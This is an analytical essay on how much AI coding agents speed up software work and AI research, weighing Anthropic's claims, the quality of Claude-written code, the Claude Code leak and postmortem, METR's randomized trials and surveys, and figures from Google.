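A productivity gain for individual researchers doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold is roughly the point at which automation compresses two years of AI progress into one. Kwa quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace".

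The verdict wasn't obvious from Anthropic's measurements. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score, and its models' scores had begun to rise between 1.9 and 4.3 times faster, depending on where one places the change in trend. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews with the company that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help, but Anthropic shared the details only with some outside reviewers. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

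Anthropic said it took its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain seriously, but it thought the gain sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, because testing promising ideas at scale also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

Kwa's result of 2.83 can fit with this because he is estimating a different quantity. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is roughly labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

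Greenblatt's formula and Anthropic's estimate nevertheless imply very different distances to the threshold. If uplift would have to rise from 4 to 40 to double the pace of research, the exponent on labor is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes research only 1.3 times faster. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would make research 2.1 times faster, and Anthropic would already have crossed its own threshold. This may be why the title of the Redwood Research post includes the claim that a true fourfold gain would "radically shorten" its author's timelines, meaning forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive.

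Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which exponent is nearer the truth. Amodei's remark to Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20 percent is one weak clue. Volume per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's model. That uplift implies a 29 percent faster pace with Greenblatt's exponent and a 9 percent faster pace with Anthropic's implied exponent, and Amodei's guess is between the two.

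Kwa expects Anthropic's overall pace to reach the doubling at an uplift of around 3.5, possibly within a year of his note. He finds the situation alarming even below that level, because the threshold counts only acceleration due to AI. Computing power is also tripling every year, and by Greenblatt's formula that alone makes research about 1.6 times faster each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times faster before the threshold was crossed.

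Anthropic has since updated its position slightly. Its August 2026 Risk Report described signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

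Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, keeps to that judgment. It describes the company's internal use of recent models as a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress", but reports no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond it. The effect could still be larger than this suggests, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If Anthropic's progress would have slowed by a third without AI, then keeping it steady would mean that AI made research one and a half times as fast as it would have been.

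Anthropic is less confident in this conclusion than in earlier ones, partly because its most concrete tests no longer distinguish between strong models. Many of the internal indicators are too sensitive to publish, and Anthropic warns that they lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. It published the card a month before the end of the quarter for which it later reported 45 times the code.

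## Is the code Claude writes for Anthropic good?

By mid-2026 Claude's code was probably about as reliable, line for line, as the code Anthropic's engineers wrote by hand. Whether people can maintain it as easily is much less certain. Anthropic also merges far more code than it used to, so the same fault rate produces many more faults. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and Claude produced some of it.

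In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The company says the evidence is clear on whether Claude's code works, but admits that its staff disagree about whether other engineers can understand and build on it.

### Does it work?

Anthropic's main evidence is the success rate of its own Claude Code sessions. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. In late 2025, then, about three in four of these sessions did not count as successes.

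Claude is grading Claude's work here, which could bias the grades. Anthropic checked a similar judge in another experiment, in which Claude models suggested the next step at difficult moments in research sessions. When the researcher's choice had turned out badly, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. When the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. That judge was not simply favoring Claude's suggestions, but the check doesn't show whether people would agree with the session grades.

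Using corrections as a signal may be a bigger weakness. An engineer corrects only what she notices. If she used to read every change and now skims most, she will interrupt less often, and the success rate will rise even if the code stays the same. Anthropic's staff can't read everything their agents write, so some of this has probably happened. But it is unlikely to explain a 50-point rise in six months, when the company also moved to much stronger models.

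Some of Claude's work can be evaluated by its results, without relying on a judge's opinion. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Similarly, the number of errors fell by a factor of a thousand after the 800 fixes of April 2026. Anthropic chose both examples and had reason to choose successes over failures.

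### Would another engineer want to inherit it?

Code that works can still be hard to change later. Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge this aspect of Claude's code. Many employees believed that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. Anthropic says there wasn't full consensus, and it expected Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. A highlighted sentence in the same post presents parity as a fact, without mentioning the disagreement.

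Wilmers and colleagues looked for harder evidence in their October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce. They compared agent-written code with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same directory. According to a detailed summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, their indicators of quality were:

- the share of code that someone deleted within 90 days
- the share that someone deleted in order to fix a bug
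- reverts, in which an engineer explicitly undoes a change
- new comments that switch off a linter, a program that flags suspicious or badly styled code
- new notes such as "TODO" or "HACK", which programmers leave beside unfinished work
- tests that someone marked as flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others

Financial Express reports that they found no significant difference on these indicators. The design is good because a weak programmer, a hectic month or a messy part of the codebase should affect both kinds of code about equally.

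The comparison could still miss a real difference between Claude's code and hand-written code. Engineers choose what to write by hand, and in interviews they said they kept the work that needed the most judgment. If the hand-written code was harder to write, equal results would make Claude look better than it is. The records of who wrote what are also imperfect. Suppose 4 percent of hand-written lines and 6 percent of Claude's are deleted within 90 days. If half the lines that the company counts as hand-written are really Claude's, the measured rate for hand-written code will be 5 percent, and the gap will shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.

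People must also notice a problem before they delete or revert code, so code can sit untouched for 90 days because it is fine or because no one has looked. Most of the indicators give little information about whether a newcomer could follow the code, which is what the staff disagreed about. Wilmers and colleagues warn that more output doesn't necessarily mean better code or a greater effect on the business. They published no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

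### Who checks the code?

Claude does much of the checking, reviewing nearly every pull request before it can merge. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experimental Labs group, called Claude a "super tough grader" of his pull requests. In remarks from February 2026 quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, he said it pointed out security holes and suggested better ways to structure the code. He also said that Claude wrote effectively all the code for most Anthropic products, and that the company had built "scaffolds" around it "to let us trust it".

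To test the reviewer, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. The company's checks at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain.

The reviewer would also have missed two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms it would have raised on harmless changes, and engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that is usually wrong. Anthropic also praises the engineers responsible for the faulty code, which implies that people wrote it. Claude may be worse at finding faults in its own code, because if it misunderstands a requirement while writing, it could misunderstand it again while reviewing.

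Human review has meanwhile become a bottleneck. An invented example shows why this matters even if Claude's code is no worse than anyone else's:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100 | 800 |
| Faulty changes, at 10 percent | 10 | 80 |
| Left after automated review catches a third | No such review | About 53 |
| Left after human review | 5, if people catch half | 48, if hurried people catch a tenth |
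| Faulty share of what ships | 5 percent | 6 percent |

The share of changes that are faulty barely moves, so a comparison of rates like the one by Wilmers and colleagues would show almost no difference, but users run into nearly ten times as many faults. Whether that is worse overall depends on how serious the faults are and how much good the other 752 changes do.

Companies outside Anthropic have the same difficulty. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, comparing firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review keeps part of the gain in coding from becoming finished software. Demirer,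 Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that gains in coding activity lead to much smaller gains in finished products.

More revisions could mean that agents write worse first drafts, that reviewers are doing their job, or that engineers now submit rougher work because an agent can easily fix it. In each case, people spend more time on review.

### The leaked source code

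At the end of March 2026, outsiders got a rare look at code that Claude had written for Anthropic. The company had released a version of Claude Code that accidentally included a source map, a file that links a compressed program back to its readable original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found it and published the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic blamed a human mistake in packaging.

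The leak embarrassed the company partly because Cherny had announced three months earlier that Claude Code wrote all of his own contributions to it, which over 30 days came to 259 pull requests and 40,000 added lines. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* sets this boast against the code itself, and the critics' main exhibits are easy to list:

- One function, a block of code that does a single job, ran to 3,167 lines.
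- One file had code nested 12 levels deep and about 486 branch points, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*.
- Another file, which builds part of the user interface, was 5,005 lines long.
- A bug had wasted 250,000 calls a day to Anthropic's models.
- The program used simple text patterns, not a language model, to guess the user's mood.

Programmers can measure a program's complexity by counting its branch points, the places where it can go one way or another. Thomas McCabe, who introduced the measure in 1976, suggested about 10 as a reasonable limit for one module. Nobody can keep hundreds of branches in mind, and an engineer who changes one can easily break another. Anthropic's definition of good code requires that another engineer can understand it, and this part of Claude Code did not meet that definition.

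The code isn't necessarily defective, since a very long function can work correctly for years and tidiness doesn't guarantee correctness. Human programmers also write functions like this, especially in young products that grow quickly, and the critics had no human-written version of Claude Code to compare it with. The length might matter less if agents do all the maintenance from now on, though someone has to understand the code when the agents get stuck.

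Some of the charges are weak. Matching text patterns is a sensible way to spot an annoyed user, even at a company that sells language models, because it is fast and uses little computing power. Vaughan's claim that the core 64,464 lines had no automated tests is also weak, because a source map normally covers only the files that go into the released program, and tests aren't among them. Anthropic has since mentioned unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which check the whole product.

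The wasted calls are a better example because they were a real defect. Claude Code condenses a long conversation when it runs out of room, and when this failed, the program kept retrying. NineTwoThree describes this as a known bug that Anthropic documented and shipped anyway. Blake Crosley, who writes technical guides to Claude Code, treats it as a past fault, since the leaked program stops after three failed attempts and the note about wasted calls is there to explain that limit. Crosley's reading fits the code better, but the fault still reached customers and lasted long enough for someone to measure the daily waste.

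### The April 2026 postmortem

A few weeks later Anthropic had to explain why Claude Code had got worse. Users had complained since early March, and on April 23 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Shipped | Change | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Claude thought less by default, to cut delays | Users found it less intelligent | April 7 |
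| March 26 | Claude Code cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself | April 10 |
| April 16 | New instructions told Claude to keep its text short | Coding quality fell, by 3 percent on one evaluation | April 20 |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, concluded that the complaints were justified and that the problems came from the harness (the software around the model), not from the models themselves.

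Only the March 26 change contained a coding bug. The other two were decisions about how the product should behave, and they would have had the same effect if a person had written the code. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the faulty code. Claude is a fair guess, since it wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code the following month, but the postmortem isn't evidence about AI authorship.

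The bug is much better evidence about how Anthropic checks its code. It got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic helped hide it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, which suggests that they had been testing a different version from the one customers used.

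When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 needed access to the other repositories that the change affected, and Anthropic is now adding that access. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single known bug, and reviewers in real use don't know which of thousands of changes contains one.

The incident also shows a limit of counting deleted lines. A fix for this bug might remove only a few lines, and in the workforce study those would count the same as a few lines deleted from an unused dashboard. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive but that it came about seven weeks after the first faulty change.

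### What outside studies find

Researchers have tested AI-written code in projects outside Anthropic, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025. The most direct test is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and then runs the project's tests on its fix. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers also reject human-written changes that had actually been merged.

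An agent that passes the tests on 80 tasks out of 100 would therefore get about 40 changes accepted. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Anthropic's engineers can also give Claude feedback and have it try again, so the study probably understates what a supervised agent can deliver. It also shows that code can pass tests, which is how many benchmarks measure success, and still not be good enough to keep.

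*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with a larger group of similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Warnings from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, rose by about 30 percent and code complexity by about 40 percent, and both increases lasted.

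Both increases probably come partly from having more code, since a larger codebase usually triggers more warnings. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar method to agents that open whole pull requests, which is closer to how Anthropic works. Warnings rose by almost a fifth and complexity by more than a third, including in projects where the agents brought little lasting gain in speed.

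Counts of actual defects are rarer. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests that AI had helped write with 150 that it assumed were written by humans. Its tool found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in the AI-assisted group. The company profits from worries about AI code, and its tool may flag habits that are typical of AI but harmless, so the figure is better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is.

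These results fit what Anthropic's staff said about late 2025, when many thought Claude's code was worse than their own. They are weaker evidence about the code Claude was writing by the summer of 2026, after several stronger models had come out. The maintainers' test would be the easiest to repeat at Anthropic. The company could take a few hundred merged changes, remove any sign of who wrote them, and ask its senior engineers which ones they would accept.

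## What did randomized trials of experienced developers find?

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed afterward that AI had saved them time. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools later that year. The new results lean toward a speed-up, but METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers refused to do half their work without AI.

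### What people expected

Earlier trials had mostly found gains. In 2023 Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, finished 56 percent faster. Paradis and colleagues measured a 21 percent speed-up on a set task at Google in 2024. Cui and colleagues ran larger experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, giving an assistant to a randomly chosen group. Those with the tool completed about 26 percent more tasks, though the estimate was quite uncertain statistically, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). Weekly pull requests rose by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but only 8 or 9 percent at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).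 Less experienced staff gained most, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no speed-up.

METR's researchers doubted that such results applied to experts doing their everyday work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming and that the models have probably seen many similar servers in training.

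### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit METR, which has contributed to system cards for both OpenAI and Anthropic (Willison, 2025). For the trial, METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old.

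Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything large into pieces of two hours or less. The developer then predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. If it wasn't, the developer could use search engines but no AI, including autocomplete.

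Because each task existed before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or more pull requests. It could only change how long the task took, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the work.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, just as Claude Code was coming out.

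### How METR made the estimate

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without it. By that method, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI. But chance had put slightly bigger tasks in the AI group. The developers had predicted that those would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. METR therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

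log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The regression estimates α, β and δ from the data. Developers made the forecast before the coin flip, so the flip could not have influenced it. The percentage change in time is then

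S = e^β − 1

METR's β is about 0.17, which corresponds to a slowdown S of 19 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for S runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the data are compatible with almost no effect, but not with the 20 percent time saving the developers thought they had made.

The researchers also checked whether the slowdown depended on how they measured time. Developers had reported their own times, so the researchers repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings. This gave a slowdown of 25 percent, compared with 24 percent from the developers' reports on the same tasks. Other developers had not yet reviewed 27 of the changes, so METR had to estimate the time that later corrections would take. Under extreme assumptions about that time, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14 and 23 percent.

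### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent. On average, they actually took 19 percent longer with AI. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts cash for accurate predictions of the result. The economists forecast savings of 39 percent and the machine learning experts 38 percent, so both groups were further off than the developers.

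The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, where 1 is a perfect match). They also had some sense of which tasks AI would help with most, but they overestimated its benefit overall. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the biggest savings, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

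That error probably helps explain the slowdown. METR allowed developers to use AI on some tasks but didn't require it, so they could have stopped if they had noticed that it was wasting their time. Because they were optimistic about it, they kept trying.

### Why they were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of hand-labeled screen recordings. They found evidence for five: the developers were over-optimistic about the AI tools, the tools were unreliable, the developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needs to know isn't written down.

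The AI's code was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes that Cursor's AI generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56 percent said they often made major changes to it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand.

A made-up case shows how this can cancel the benefit. Suppose each attempt with AI takes 10 minutes of prompting and reading, and each accepted change saves 20 minutes of programming. Ten attempts take 100 minutes, and if the developer accepts 4.4 of them, she saves 88. She loses 12 minutes, even though she saw the AI do 20 minutes of work in moments several times that day. She would break even at an acceptance rate of 50 percent.

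In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent.

AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks because they already worked well without it. A developer who has maintained a project for five years often knows which line to change before opening the file, but on an unfamiliar task would have to look things up. One developer using a feature of the version control system for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. The AI also lacked the information that one odd line had to stay because older data depended on it.

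METR warns against relying on any single explanation, since dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

### Objections to the trial

The trial made 246 random assignments, which is enough to estimate the effect for these developers, but it included only 16 people, so it is weaker evidence about developers in general. Three quarters of the participants were slower with AI, so one or two extreme cases did not produce the result. The confidence interval became somewhat wider when the researchers used a method that treats the participants as a sample of a wider group. The main interval starts only 2 percentage points above zero, so it could not widen much before including no effect.

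The trial may also have drawn too few developers who rely on AI all day, since they had little reason to join an experiment that would take it away half the time. No one raised this concern during recruitment, but one developer said afterward that he would probably not join another such trial for that reason.

Critics also point to a lack of practice. Almost all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44 percent had used Cursor before, and their training was a short call in which they learned to prompt it, accept changes and undo them. Kwa thinks inexperience explains part of the slowdown, but the trial gives that view little support. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one person with more than 50 hours worked roughly 25 percent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer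 corrected his earlier answer to say he had more than 100 hours of experience. He had been slower with AI, and including him would bring the estimated effect for heavy users to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

The trial's most important limit is its setting. The developers did small, well-defined jobs on code they knew deeply, in projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. They don't claim that AI slowed down most programmers in 2025, though some headlines gave that impression.

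In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a LessWrong post, one participant wrote that in ordinary work he had often lost AI's gains by looking at social media while a prompt was running and continuing long after it had finished. He thought he had been more disciplined during the trial. The researchers later gave him an estimate for his own tasks that ranged from 200 percent slower to 40 percent faster. He reasonably doubted that this proved his memory wrong. Each person did only a handful of tasks, so the results are some evidence about the average but very little about any one developer.

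### The follow-up that METR could not finish

METR started a new trial in August 2025, when many programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases under much the same rules. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

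| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they can't rule out that AI made no difference. Some people online still began to quote the 18 percent as a measured gain. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR presented no such finding, since it had abandoned the estimate as too compromised to rely on. The 18 percent also isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because six of the original 16 developers are missing and the ten who returned were by definition still willing to do half their work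 without AI.

### Which way the problems push the result

Most of the trial's problems probably made AI look less useful than it was. An increasing share of developers did not want to give up AI for half their tasks, so METR lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

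Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47 percent. If she leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial measures no saving.

METR's regression would understate the gain even if she submitted all ten. It averages proportional changes across tasks, so a 20-hour job counts no more than a two-hour one. On this list it would report a saving of about 21 percent, less than half the share of hours she would save. The method suits a tool that speeds up every task by a similar proportion, but agents seem to speed up different tasks by very different proportions.

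METR (2026) lists several other problems, and they don't all point the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so fewer people were willing to work without AI | Too low |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks once they learned that AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them | Too low, if they gave up on the slowest ones |
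| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken | Either way |
| The finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests | Either way |
| Developers chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents | Too high, if the extra tasks were worth less |

The third row matters more as people run several agents at once. Suppose an engineer has three tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. With agents, each takes three hours, but she runs them side by side and finishes all three in three hours. Timing each task separately would suggest that AI made her 50 percent slower, even though she finished the work in half the time.

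METR believes its estimate is likely a lower limit on the true speed-up for these developers, and that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It also calls the estimate a bad proxy for the real effect and the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. The selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits its effect on the estimate, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

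*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent in METR's data and finds gains of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the task and the developer. Adding back the missing tasks and people, under assumptions chosen to favor AI, gives a speed-up of 20 percent. The author presents that figure as a test of how much selection could matter, not as a best guess. No reanalysis can measure the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

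### What 349 people said about themselves

METR then ran a survey, a method it had shown to be unreliable. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and it published the answers in May (METR, 2026). Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked about speed and value separately, because a dashboard that AI builds quickly may add little to a project. It asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI, while the median answer for speed was 3 times as fast.

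The same people remembered a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025 and expected a 2.5-times gain for March 2027. March 2025 falls in the middle of METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The people surveyed did different work from the trial's developers, and some may really have gained, but the trial is a good reason to doubt their memories.

METR found more reasons for doubt in the answers. Its own staff, who know about the trial, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. They may be better calibrated, or overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the resulting work of two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. It believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive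 work for only one of the seven, and it thought that this person had gained more in speed than in value.

The sample isn't representative. Many respondents came from METR's own networks, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. METR paid about 70 percent of participants an average of $200.

In a separate METR analysis, Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of actual work by METR's technical staff and estimated how much time the agent had saved, according to METR's *Notes*. METR (2026) treats the resulting factor as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

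### Is there a newer trial?

No one seems to have published a randomized trial of experienced developers using the agents of late 2026. METR's list of research notes includes none up to the middle of November. It had proposed several ways around its difficulties in February:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out
- assigning whole developers to work with or without AI, which stops them from withholding particular tasks but makes refusals more likely and the estimate less precise
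- giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which prevents selection but returns to the artificial exercises of earlier trials

In early 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial of how AI help affects learning. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, used a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a test of their understanding and weren't significantly faster. Neither beginners learning a tool nor maintainers who know their code well resemble an engineer at Anthropic who delegates routine work to several agents.

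Reviews of the wider literature confirm that the evidence is patchy. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study uses about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support claims that ignore context. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that every study it reviewed tested autocomplete or chat tools. That is a little too strong, because METR's developers used Cursor's agent feature on 55 percent of the tasks where AI was allowed. But those agents needed a person to check almost everything, and 75 percent of the developers read every line the AI wrote.

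### What the trials can tell us about Anthropic

The trials are most useful for judging what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Skilled developers who had just spent weeks using AI on familiar code were wrong about whether it had helped them. So the estimate by Anthropic's researchers that AI has quadrupled their output is, by itself, weak evidence for any particular number.

METR's developers thought a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7, which is close to the 2.5 that Kwa gets from the company's line counts. The agreement may be luck. Nothing shows that the error is proportional, or that it has stayed the same size as the tools have improved and people have learned what the tools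 are good at. But an error as large as the one in the trial would still leave Anthropic's staff with a large gain, and the error would have to exceed a factor of 4 to turn their estimate into a slowdown.

METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys also count the time they would need by hand for tasks they would never have started without AI. But the wording of the March 2026 poll should exclude such tasks.

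The 19 percent slowdown is not a useful estimate for Anthropic, whose engineers have much stronger models and far more practice with AI than the developers in the trial. They also know their codebase less well. Anthropic's technical departments nearly tripled in a year, so most of their staff had been there for less than a year, and METR found AI most useful on tasks that were new to the person doing them.

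Some causes of the slowdown could still affect Anthropic. Its codebase, like all large ones, has unwritten rules, and in 2025 its engineers said they kept some work for themselves partly because it needed such context. Checking AI output is also still slow. METR's developers spent time reading nearly all of it. Anthropic's engineers can't read most of what their agents produce, so they save that time but run more risk of accepting faults.

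METR's difficulties suggest that a trial inside Anthropic would be even harder to run. Open-source volunteers were already refusing to work without AI in 2025, and an engineer who directs several agents would have to completely change how she works for each task assigned to be done without AI. The company could instead randomize which model an engineer gets, for instance by using the newest Claude for half of the tasks and the previous version for the other half. Few people would refuse to take part. The result would show how much more the newer model helps with real work, but not how much an engineer gains from AI altogether.

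## Do other companies see similar gains?

Other companies report much smaller gains. Microsoft engineers merged about a quarter more pull requests after they started using coding agents. A company that gave its developers unlimited AI access doubled its pull requests per developer, but researchers credit AI with only part of that increase. These studies did not assign the tools at random, so they are weaker evidence than a randomized trial that AI caused the gains, though they cover far more people than METR's trials.

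### Google's own figures

In October 2026 Pichai said that code submissions at Google had risen 30 percent in the four weeks since it launched its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change that has gone wrong, had fallen by a third. Mint, which reported the remarks, cautions that they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

Google's 30 percent gain comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, made while engineers were trying something new. Some of the changes were also so recent that problems had had little time to appear. Google's engineers already used AI to generate most of their new code, so the 30 percent is the gain from a better model, whereas Anthropic measures its 45-fold rise from 2024, before Claude Code existed. Multiplying output by 45 would take 14 or 15 successive gains of 30 percent.

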